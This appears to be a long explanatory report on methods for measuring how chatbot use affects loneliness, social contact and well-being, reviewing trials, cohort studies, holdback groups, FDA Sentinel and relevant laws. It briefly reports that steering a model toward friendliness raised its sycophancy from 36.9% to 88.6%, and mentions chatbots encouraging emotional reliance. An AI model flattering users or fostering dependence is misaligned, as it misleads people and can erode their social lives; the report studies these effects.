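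The prices for a mass deactivation are less certain than the price for quitting alone, because students thought, on average, that the Instagram deactivation had only about a 45% chance of going ahead. But those who thought it more likely were more eager to see the platform go. The researchers also asked about navigation apps, which people have little social reason to use, and users wanted to keep those even when everyone would lose them. So the answers don't just reflect a general dislike of technology companies.

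This literature has no comparable study of chatbots. The pressure to keep using one would probably come more from fear of falling behind than from fear of missing out. A student may think that essays written with ChatGPT have raised the standard, and that she can't stop using it unless her classmates do. But someone who asks a chatbot for recipes doesn't need anyone else to use it, so the trap is unlikely to explain why they keep using it.

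A deactivation experiment could distinguish these explanations at little extra expense. At the end of the break, researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants how it had affected loneliness on average. They would then ask every participant how much she would need to be paid to stop again, and how much she would need if everyone at her college or workplace stopped too. If the informed half ask for less than the others, they had not been taking the product's effect on loneliness into account. If they ask for just as much, they probably think the product is worth that effect, and whether they have been harmed then depends on whether an effect that people knowingly accept can still be bad for them.

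## Following users over time to measure outcomes

To learn what a year of chatbot use does to someone, researchers have to follow people who start or continue using a chatbot and compare them with similar people whose use differs. A two-week break from using one can't show this. Researchers can assign the difference in use at random, observe differences that arise in ordinary life, or compare users who received a feature from the developer early with those who received it later.

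| Design | When to choose it | Main threat to a causal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trial that assigns use | The effect should appear within weeks, and it is safe to ask people to use the chatbot | People drop out or ignore their assignment, more in one group than in another |
| Trial that assigns a model's style | Researchers suspect one behaviour and can change it | The styles differ in more than that behaviour |
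| Cohort study with repeated surveys | The effect may take years, or assigning use would be unethical | People whose lives are getting worse may turn to the chatbot |
| Staggered release | A feature will soon reach everyone | Something else changes for the early users at the same time |
| Long-term holdback group | The effect of a feature may build up over months | Users without the feature leave or find it elsewhere |
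| Linkage of usage logs to surveys or official records | The harm should appear in grades, prescriptions or hospital visits | Heavy users differ from light users, and people who consent differ from those who refuse |

### Trials that assign use or style

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four-week trial that accompanied OpenAI's study of emotional use. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss open-ended, personal or impersonal topics.

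When time spent with the chatbot was held equal, people who used either of its voices ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on what appears to be the questionnaire's four-point scale. They were also less emotionally dependent on it. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, by 0.03 points, but less dependent.

Once the analysis holds chatting time equal, it no longer compares groups that random assignment made similar, because the voices themselves made people talk longer. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. A text user who chatted for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users, while an engaging-voice user who did so was typical.

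In the trial's best-known result, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more dependent on it, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the trial is a cohort study. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, but they had not been assigned to see it that way, so the same caution applies.

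Everyone in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbot use caused the slight falls in loneliness and socializing. The researchers say the holidays or the season could explain them. The three-week trial of flattering advice avoided this problem by including people who had no chatbot.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a model behaved like a friend to its users. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, and added or subtracted it while the model wrote. At the highest of five settings, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user, while at the lowest it was cold and formal. In simulated tests,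 users could get a model to drop a similar style set by a system prompt, but the steered model's style barely changed.

The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People rated the relationship-seeking versions as no more helpful than the relationship-avoiding ones but more engaging, by 11 points out of 100 in the first session and only 4 by the twentieth. Yet each week they felt sadder that the conversations had ended (by 6 points) and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (also by 6 points). A developer who collected ratings only after the first session would have overestimated the appeal of the relationship-seeking versions and missed the growing attachment.

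Kirk and colleagues found no effect of this style on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). People assigned to discuss personal problems ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking for the model and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell. About 23% came to like the model less but feel sadder about parting from it, and the relationship-seeking versions produced one extra person with this pattern for every 23 users. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on only four weekly answers about sadness per person and a test for an effect in only one direction.

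The steering changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6% across a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used, so some of the attachment could come from the model's agreement rather than its warmth. The trial also can't show the effect of using a chatbot at all, because the comparison group that had only one session came from a separate study, and people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

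A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) did include an activity without AI. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student each day, writing a one-sentence journal entry each day, or chatting each day with "Sam", a chatbot designed as a caring friend. The study was preregistered, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

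Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. But on day 15, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, though students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. The researchers suspect that people also need to give support, which a chatbot does not need. They stress that they did not find that chatbots make people lonelier, and that isolated older people might benefit more than students, who are surrounded by potential friends.

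### How many people a study needs

The UBC trial found no advantage for the chatbot over the journal, but it could easily have missed a small one. The rule of 16/d² people per group used so far is a rounded version of a formula that is easy to derive. With *n* people in each of two groups, the uncertainty (standard error) of the difference between their averages is √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times that large:

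d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n = 15.7/d²

| True difference | People per group at the end | People to enrol per group if 39% finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 174 | about 450 |
| 0.2 | 392 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | about 4,000 |

The last column uses the completion rate in the trial by Fang and colleagues, where 981 of 2,539 people finished.

If the UBC groups were equal in size, each had about 99 students. By the formula, a trial of that size could reliably detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. If the chatbot reduced loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations more than the journal did, the trial would have detected the difference only about 29% of the time. Adjusting for students' loneliness at the start would improve those odds, but the finding that the chatbot was "no more effective than journaling" still rules out only a large benefit.

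Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people at each of their five settings, almost exactly the number needed to detect an effect of 0.2. Because their main comparison pooled the two friendlier settings and the two colder ones, and adjusted for people's earlier scores, their intervals extend only about 0.05 either side of the estimate. Their failure to find an effect on emotional health is therefore much more informative than the UBC result, at least for four weeks of short conversations.

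The formula also gives a reason to question the voice results. Fang and colleagues had about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups. Starting loneliness predicted final loneliness very closely in their data, so adjusting for it should lower the smallest difference they could reliably detect to about 0.1 standard deviations. They report a difference of about 0.05 as highly significant (p = 0.005). By this rough calculation, it should not have reached significance, so the finding that voice is beneficial needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

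### Whether loneliness or companion use comes first

Trials that last a few weeks cannot show what happens over a year. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. This let them test whether people who felt lonely in one survey used chatbots more by the next, and whether people who used chatbots more felt lonelier by the next.

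Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, greater isolation predicted more chatbot use later, and more use predicted greater isolation later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The broader measure is more stable, so it may respond too slowly to show a change within four months, or the single question may pick up passing moods. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

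The order of events also can't rule out a third cause. A man whose marriage is failing may start talking to a chatbot in March and feel isolated by July, even though the chatbot did nothing to isolate him. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the surveys asked about breakups, moves and other major events, and that none of these predicted more chatbot use. This makes those events a less likely explanation, but surveys can't cover every reason a person's life gets worse. Surveys four months apart can also get the order wrong if loneliness and chatbot use affect each other within days.

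*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the characters intensively at the start tended to continue, and later used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. Users who were heavily engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (β = −0.17) and had lower well-being.

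The paper's data support a weaker claim than its subtitle, which says that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being "through lower human interaction". The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use and well-being it is supposed to connect. A woman who lost her friends during the year and then turned to a character for company would produce the same pattern as one who saw less of her friends because she spent time with a character. Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. The path through human contact is also small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average would be about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being through this path. A third survey, with contact measured each time, would show whether the use or the loss of contact came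 first.

### Replika users before and after adoption

Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a cohort from what people have already written. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched Reddit for people who mentioned "my Replika" (Replika is a companion app) and collected all their posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who had posted similar things but belonged to forums about ChatGPT and its rivals, voice assistants, or films and cute animals.

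They then used a method called *difference-in-differences*:

effect = (change among Replika users) − (change among matched users)

Suppose the share of posts expressing loneliness rises from 1.0% to 1.8% among Replika users and from 0.5% to 0.7% among the others. The estimated effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 percentage points. Subtracting each group's starting level removes any stable difference between them, such as Replika users always having been lonelier. The method assumes that without Replika, the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

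In the real data, the share of posts with signs of loneliness rose 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, depending on the group used. The share with signs of suicidal thoughts rose 0.61 to 1.39 points more. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which Yuan and colleagues count as a possible benefit. In interviews, 18 users of companion apps described both feeling comforted and withdrawing from other people.

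The weakest part of this study is how it dates when people started using Replika. Someone may use Replika for months before posting about it, and may finally post because things are going badly. The period studied begins in January 2023, shortly before Replika removed a feature that many users valued. Anyone who first came to a forum to grieve the change would count as a new adopter whose mood then darkened. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared forum posts before and after the removal to test whether it caused mourning and worse mental health. Joining a forum about companionship may also lead people to write more openly about loneliness without feeling lonelier.

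### Why some studies find that companions reduce loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) was more favourable, finding that companions relieved loneliness about as much as interacting with another person did. A marketing professor quoted by Schoenberger called this rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

The difference between momentary and lasting effects probably explains much of the conflict. A lonely person may feel better within half an hour because a chatbot listened, yet be just as lonely two weeks later because she still has nobody to call. The UBC students' mood improved after each chat, but their loneliness stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that the friendlier versions improved people's mood more after a conversation, but that this benefit shrank over the month and had no detectable effect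 on emotional health.

The studies also use different comparison groups. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which people became less lonely than a group given no intervention. Doing any daily activity while researchers checked in could have contributed to that. The UBC trial controlled for this by comparing the chatbot with journaling, and found no advantage for the chatbot. The abstention trial, in which people became less lonely without AI assistants, compared using them with whatever people did instead, which sometimes included asking a relative.

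The amount of use also matters. Five minutes of assigned chatbot use a day leaves plenty of time for friends, but a Character.AI user who chooses to spend every evening on the app might have none left. But people who choose to use it that much are also the most likely to have been lonely already.

A single trial could test most of these explanations. Researchers would assign lonely people to a chatbot companion, a human texting partner, a journal or nothing, and measure loneliness right after each session, at two weeks and at six months. If the chatbot reduces loneliness as much as the human partner right after each session but less at six months, both sets of findings are right.

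### Staggered releases and holdback groups

Developers routinely run experiments on their users, so they can study long-term effects without recruiting anyone to use a chatbot. When Replika removed a feature, researchers could only compare the same users before and after the change. If a developer makes such a change in stages, users it hasn't reached yet can serve as a comparison group, as colleges that didn't yet have Facebook did during its staged rollout.

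In a staggered release, the developer divides users into groups and gives the feature to one group each month, in random order. Letting volunteers go first would bias the comparison, because people who ask for a new companion feature probably differ from those who don't. The developer also has to avoid treating the early groups differently in any other way, such as by sending them a promotional email.

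Effects that grow over time can also mislead analysts. Suppose a memory feature reduces people's weekly time with friends by one minute for every month they have had it. Group A gets it in January and group B in March. Between March and May, both groups lose two minutes, so an analyst who uses group A as the comparison for group B will conclude that the feature has no effect. The right comparison is a group that does not have the feature yet. Once every group has it, no valid comparison remains, even though a slow harm may have only just started.

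A *holdback group* solves this by keeping a small random share of users, perhaps 1%, without the feature for a year or more. It is the best choice for harms that build up slowly, and model updates do little to distort the comparison because both groups receive them at the same time. It is unsuitable for a safety feature that the developer already has good reason to think protects people.

Researchers must survey everyone in both groups, including those who have left. Imagine two groups of 10,000 users, each with 1,000 lonely people, and a memory feature that makes nobody lonelier but persuades lonely people to stay:

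| After a year | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely users who stay | 800 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Other users who stay | 4,500 of 9,000 | 4,500 of 9,000 |
| Share of remaining users who are lonely | 15.1% | 10.0% |

A survey inside the app would make it look as if memory had raised loneliness by half. If a feature harms people and the worst affected leave, the same kind of survey can hide the harm. Users in the holdback group may also get the feature from a competitor, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect.

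### Choosing and linking outcomes

The UBC chatbot would have looked helpful if researchers had measured only how people felt after a chat. Researchers should choose at least one outcome that reflects ordinary life. They should also name their main outcome before they see the data, because Folk and Dunn's two measures could have supported different conclusions.

People do not reliably report even how the product behaves. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants used a model with no memory of earlier conversations. Among them, those given a friendlier version rated it 13 points higher out of 100 for seeming to remember than those given a less friendly one.

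Behaviour is harder to distort than self-reports. Kirk and colleagues let participants decide at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The 44% who did had also reported more sadness at parting. The friendlier and colder versions of the model did not differ significantly overall in how many participants chose to say goodbye, although they did in reported sadness. The UBC researchers checked who continued the activity after the study and found that students with a human partner were the most likely to.

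Other people can supply information that the user can't. At the start of the study, a participant could name five friends and let researchers contact one at random each month to ask how often the two have met. The random choice matters because a participant would probably pick her closest friend, who is likely to be the last one she stops seeing.

Researchers can also link surveys to usage logs. Fang and colleagues did this with participants' consent, and OpenAI removed personal details before passing the conversations to MIT. Linking logs to school or health records lets researchers follow people who have stopped answering surveys. Nearly every pupil has school grades, so they suit a study of lost learning. Health records cover only people who seek care, and neither kind of record shows whether someone has drifted away from a friend.

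Linking chatbot use to records such as prescriptions lets researchers measure outcomes, but it doesn't make the comparison between heavy and light users fair. Combining it with a randomized release or a holdback group solves this, provided that researchers ask for consent before they assign anyone, so that the feature can't influence who agrees. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% in the share of users who receive a prescription each year would take about 14,700 people in each group, which is large but manageable for a developer.

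### Dropout, model updates and the shrinking pool of non-users

Zhang and colleagues lost 743 of their 1,182 participants, about 700 of them because they were no longer active on Prolific, the site used to recruit them. Researchers who plan to follow people for a year should therefore get permission to contact them directly by email or phone. Participants whose initial chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense than average had about 37% lower odds of returning, so the study lost many of the heavy users whose outcomes were most important to measure.

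Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout with a model of who returns, based partly on how many paid tasks people had completed on Prolific. This works if experience with online tasks affects whether people answer a survey but is otherwise unrelated to their well-being. The two might well be related for someone who spends all day alone at home doing paid surveys.

Excluding participants can bias results in the same way as dropout. Fang and colleagues removed people who skipped three days in a row or sent very few messages. If the neutral voice bored people into skipping days, the people left in that group were those who liked it. As in a deactivation experiment, comparing the groups as assigned is safer, but this requires surveying people even after they stop using the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues paid an hourly wage with bonuses for completed weeks, and 91% of those who began the conversations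 reached the end, a rate that did not differ between versions.

The chatbot may change during a long study. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by running an open model that nobody else could update. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's records and couldn't tell whether its models or rules had changed. Freezing the model prevents updates from affecting the results, but the product may be obsolete by the time those results appear. A study lasting years should therefore let the model change, record which version was used in each conversation, and give all groups each update on the same day.

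Researchers also have fewer and fewer non-users to compare users with. Adults who still avoid AI altogether may be older, poorer or more suspicious of technology than everyone else. In an experiment, people assigned to use no chatbot may use one anyway. If 30% of them do, and everyone in the other group uses the chatbot, researchers need about 800 people per group instead of 392 to detect a true effect of 0.2.

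In Folk and Dunn's surveys, only 26% to 30% of people had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, so researchers can still recruit many people who do not use one for companionship. They could randomly encourage half of these people to try it, but few would. If encouragement raises use by 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on those who start becomes 0.04 across the group, and the study needs about 9,800 people per group. Following people who have not yet started is more practical if it begins soon, especially with children, many of whom will first use a chatbot during the study. Researchers would then have several years of data on friendships and grades from before first use, which they can no longer collect for most adults.

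## Combining the methods into a monitoring programme and judging one

Developers cannot follow every user for years or run every test on every feature. They have to choose methods based on the harm they suspect, because a method that works well for one kind of harm can miss another completely.

| Class of harm | Method that can detect it | Method that can't | Time to a first answer | Typical false alarm |
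|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects users like | Random assignment to two versions, with ratings and an outside outcome for the same people | Thumbs ratings, even in an A/B test | A day for one conversation, about three weeks for social life | The comparison version is harsh, and flattery gets the blame for the difference |
| Influence and errors users do not notice | A slanted and a neutral assistant, with a test of opinions or accuracy before any question about bias | Asking users whether the chatbot influenced them | Days to weeks | A shift in opinion that fades within days |
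| Harm to users who cannot report | Clinical records, relatives and simulated users | A user survey, or a trial that excludes people at risk | Days for a simulation, months for records | An illness that began before the heavy use |
| Damage that comes late | Tests without the tool, and a holdback group that lasts a year or more | A trial of a few weeks | Three months for a fading skill, years for a career | A change in the mix of users, or a decline that non-users share |

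Conversation analysis can't confirm any of these harms by itself, but it can help developers decide which ones to test for. If many users say they cancel plans to keep chatting, the developer has a reason to run a trial that measures the product's effect on friendships. An abstention experiment tests the whole product at once, so it suits a harm whose cause nobody has guessed. A large developer might run simulated users before every release, analyse conversations monthly, survey random users every quarter, keep a holdback group for each major feature, and once a year pay people to stop using the product.

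### How the FDA looks for drug harms

Drug regulators had to make the same change from waiting for reports to searching for harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still relies partly on reports, and said in a March 2026 press release that it receives about 6 million a year for all the products it regulates. But most drug reactions are never reported, and in 2007 Congress ordered the agency to build a system that could search the records of at least 100 million patients for them.

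The agency built Sentinel, which works like this, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025):

1. Insurers and health systems convert their records to a common format, so that one program can read them all.
2. The operations centre writes a program that defines who took the drug, whom to compare them with and which diagnoses to count.
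3. Each record holder runs the program on its own data and returns only summary results.
4. The centre combines the summaries into a report for the FDA.

The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains that each partner keeps its own data and controls who can see it. In April 2024, the system covered 128.7 million people whose records were still growing.

A recent FDA investigation shows how reports and active searches can be combined. In July 2023, the agency began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking GLP-1 drugs, such as Wegovy. Through Sentinel, it compared 1,161,983 people with type 2 diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1,081,155 who had started another kind of diabetes drug (FDA, 2026). Both groups had the same illness and were starting a new treatment, which makes them easier to compare than patients and healthy people. The FDA found no higher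 risk of intentional self-harm among the GLP-1 users. Medical records show self-harm only when someone seeks care, but the agency also pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and again found no increased risk. In January 2026, it asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from three weight-loss drugs.

Sentinel has also helped with harm to patients who can't report it. The FDA used it to study how often children's blood sugar fell dangerously during treatment with beta-blockers, but only because a doctor had recognized and published one case in an infant. The drugs' labels now describe the risk for children and for anyone unable to communicate the symptoms.

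Since 2022, the FDA has also searched for harms that nobody suspected by scanning a wide range of diagnoses among new users of a drug. For semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy, the scan flagged nausea, a known side effect. It also flagged obesity and sleep apnoea, which many patients probably had already. A similar scan of companion apps would flag loneliness even if the apps had no effect, because lonely people download them. Only two of these scans have led to a further safety review, and the FDA closed both reviews at a preliminary stage.

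The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a December meeting with drug companies, counts 784 completed Sentinel analyses since 2016. They contributed to 12 labelling changes and one product withdrawal. Sentinel's operations centre publishes the results of every routine analysis, including those that find no problem.

### What chatbots lack

There is no common record of outcomes for chatbot users, because events such as the end of a friendship don't generate insurance claims. Even illnesses can be hard to study with Sentinel. Between 2022 and 2024, the Sentinel Operations Center counted 43 safety concerns that the system couldn't study because diagnostic codes didn't describe the relevant condition well enough. Another 25 needed longer records than Sentinel had, often because cancers take years to appear. In nine cases, researchers couldn't see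 which medicines people had bought without a prescription, and insurers have no record of chatbot use either.

The relevant records are also split between organisations. An insurer can see that a patient filled a prescription in March and went to hospital in May. With chatbots, the developer knows who used the product, but a school or hospital knows what happened next. If each of them ran the same program on its own records, the developer might count 40,000 heavy users in a city and the hospitals 3,000 admissions for psychosis, but no one could tell whether any of the patients were heavy users. To find out, researchers would have to link individual records, with the users' consent.

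Chatbots also change over time, while a tablet contains the same drug from one year to the next. Someone who started using a chatbot in January may have used three different models by June, and Sentinel's method of following people from their first prescription would combine the effects of all three.

Finally, in the United States and most other countries, developers don't need a regulator's permission to release a chatbot, so no regulator can make a study a condition of release. By contrast, when the FDA reviews a new drug, it asks whether reports and Sentinel can answer any remaining safety questions. If they can't, it can require the manufacturer to run a study. From 2022 to 2024, the agency recorded 134 safety concerns that Sentinel could not assess adequately, and 125 of them arose before approval.

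In November 2025, the FDA told drug companies that it planned to move all of Sentinel's data to one central platform, where its own staff could run analyses. In 2026, the FDA was still consulting possible contractors, according to its *Sentinel 3.0 2026 Updated Market Research*. For chatbots, Sentinel's original design is probably the better model, because few people would want a government database of their conversations.

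### A worked plan for persistent memory

A developer can run a useful study without any of this, because it can choose at random which users get a new feature. Suppose the developer is about to add *persistent memory*, which lets a chatbot recall a user's earlier conversations. All the numbers in this plan are assumptions.

1. The developer writes down the harm it suspects. A chatbot that already knows about a user's boss and her sister's divorce is easy to confide in, so she may see less of her friends. The main question will be "On how many of the last 14 days did you spend time in person with a friend or relative you don't live with?" The average answer is 5 days, with a standard deviation of 4.
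2. It decides how large a loss would be unacceptable, and chooses 0.4 days per fortnight. That is about ten days a year, or 0.1 standard deviations.
3. It recruits 12,000 randomly chosen users for a paid study in which features may vary, and asks them the main question. Only then does it assign them, giving half of them memory and withholding it from the rest for six months.
4. It surveys both groups after one, three and six months, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. In each group, 4,000 people complete the last survey.
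5. It publishes its rule before the study starts. If the memory group has lost at least 0.25 days at six months compared with the other group, memory will be off by default, and users who want to switch it on will see the result first.

The trigger is lower than the unacceptable loss because estimates vary by chance. With 4,000 people in each group, the standard error is 4 × √(2/4,000), or 0.09 days. If the true loss were exactly 0.4 days, a trigger of 0.4 days would miss it half the time, because half the estimates would be lower. A trigger of 0.25 days would catch it about 95% of the time. If memory had no effect, the estimate would reach 0.25 days by chance less than once in 300 studies.

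Here is one possible set of results, in days per fortnight:

| Survey | With memory | Without memory | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.02 | 5.00 | +0.02 | −0.13 to 0.17 |
| Three months | 4.88 | 5.01 | −0.13 | −0.29 to 0.03 |
| Six months | 4.69 | 5.00 | −0.31 | −0.49 to −0.13 |

A developer that stopped after one month would have declared memory harmless. At six months the loss passes the trigger, and the developer has to act. It should use the earlier surveys only to stop the study for a very large loss, say more than 0.4 days. If it acted on a statistically significant difference in any of the three surveys, its chance of a false alarm could rise from 5% to as much as 14%.

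The developer must also check who dropped out. If one group has 2% more finishers than the other, discarding that group's most extreme finishers could move the result by 0.2 days, which is most of the loss in this example. The developer should report this worst case.

A result of −0.05 days would also have been informative, because its interval, from −0.23 to 0.13, would exclude a loss of 0.4 days. The developer could then say that memory doesn't reduce social contact by that much on average over six months. It couldn't say this about its loneliest users, because the study would have too few of them. If 600 finishers in each group had nobody to confide in at the start, the study could reliably detect a loss among them only if it was about 0.65 days or more. To detect a loss of 0.4 days, the developer would need to recruit more such users until about 1,600 in each group finished.

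The plan is also far too small to rule out a rare harm such as psychosis. The developer would have to investigate that with simulated patients and clinical records.

### What laws and promises require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to naming covert influence as a harm. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of substantially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies even if the manipulation is unintended, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. So it could cover a slanted writing assistant whose maker never noticed the slant.

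But to enforce the ban against a slant that users don't notice, a regulator would need to detect it with an experiment like those on slanted assistants. It would also have to show that significant harm was likely. A recital of the Act, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions sufficiently important effects on physical or psychological health or financial interests. A slight change of opinion on school funding would probably not qualify, even if it happened to millions of people.

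The Act also requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. This requirement could bring a case like Adam Raine's to a regulator once someone had connected the death to the chatbot. It wouldn't reveal a gradual rise in loneliness, because there would be no specific date or identifiable victim to report.

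*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for those providers to meet their duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks under the code: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and loss of control over AI. Providers have to look for manipulation before anyone complains, so the code could lead them to unreported harm. Google DeepMind's experiment with covert goals is the kind of study that would help. However, a test of what a model can do when told to manipulate people may miss what an ordinary product does to them by accident. Lost skills and emotional dependence aren't among the four risks, although providers are also expected to identify other risks to public health.

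California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it may well cover general assistants that people also confide in. Operators must have a protocol to prevent suicidal content and refer users in crisis to help. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

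From July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they follow. The California Assembly described an earlier version of the bill that would have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user or the chatbot raised them, and to publish a summary of regular independent audits. The final law requires no audits, and the annual report may contain only the referral count and the protocols.

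A count of referrals can make a worse product look safer. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 users in crisis. One detects and refers 900 of them, and the other detects and refers 300. In the state's data, the second appears to have fewer users in trouble. The law requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods, but it doesn't require them to report the measurements. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but only if they know that the chatbot injured them.

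In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models. Such a test can catch a reply that encourages a user to drop her friends, even if she would have liked the reply, but it can't show whether she actually drops them.

### Questions for an auditor

An auditor who has to judge a developer's monitoring can learn a great deal from five questions.

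1. *Was the outcome fixed in advance?* The auditor should ask for a dated plan and compare it with the published results. The plan should name one main outcome, the difference that would trigger a change, and what the change would be. Departures from a plan can be reasonable, as in the two-week trial without AI assistants, where the researchers disclosed them.
2. *Who held the data?* In a Sentinel study, insurers and health systems hold the records, and the drug's manufacturer doesn't run the analysis. A chatbot developer usually holds the logs, builds the classifier and writes the report. The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment, in which academics controlled the analysis, was a workable compromise. An auditor should at least be able to rerun the code on a random sample.
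3. *Would the developer have published a null result, or a bad one?* The auditor needs a list of every study the developer started. Suppose a feature does harm, and the developer runs three small studies that each have a 29% chance of detecting it. The chance that at least one finds nothing is 98%, so the developer can nearly always publish a reassuring result that is perfectly genuine.
4. *Was the study large enough to find the effect?* The auditor should check whether the interval around the estimate excludes a harm that would matter.
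5. *Did the study include the people most at risk?* If the developer excluded them, or they refused to join or dropped out, the auditor should ask how else it looked for harm among them.

### What developers can object

At $5 a survey, the roughly 40,000 answers in the memory plan would cost about $200,000, plus the cost of the extra recruits. A large developer could easily afford this, but a small one could not afford it for every feature, so most developers should begin with features that have a plausible way of doing harm. Small companies could also share the cost of a study, much as drug companies help fund Sentinel through their FDA fees. Running the current version of Sentinel for up to 18 months will cost as much as $31.7 million, according to HigherGov (2026), which lists government contracts.

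The greater drawback for a company may be legal risk. A study that finds harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, as Meta's Project Mercury did, and a company can avoid that risk by not doing the study. This is a good reason to require every large developer to do such studies, or to have a public body run them.

Developers can also say that troubled people use chatbots more, so a link between use and harm may be misleading. That is a fair criticism of usage logs and hospital records, but not of a randomized holdback group, which a developer can set up more easily than anyone else. Careful studies can also clear a product of suspicion. If the FDA had relied on reports alone, the makers of GLP-1 drugs would probably still have to print the warning about suicidal thoughts.

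The objection that monitoring is paternalistic applies mainly to what a developer does with the results. Measuring how often people see their friends does not restrict their choices. In the memory plan, users can still switch the feature on after reading how it affected other users.

The strongest objection is that nobody has agreed on how much harm is too much. The limit of 0.4 days in the memory plan is a judgment, and a user who loves the feature might accept a larger loss. Drug regulators have no universal limit either. In October 2024, an FDA advisory committee considered whether to recommend sotagliflozin for people with type 1 diabetes and kidney disease. After reviewing evidence that included Sentinel's figures on a dangerous complication of diabetes, it voted 11 to 3 that the data did not show that the benefits outweighed the risks. A chatbot developer could ask a panel of users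 and outside researchers to vote on its proposed limit, and publish the result before the first survey is sent.
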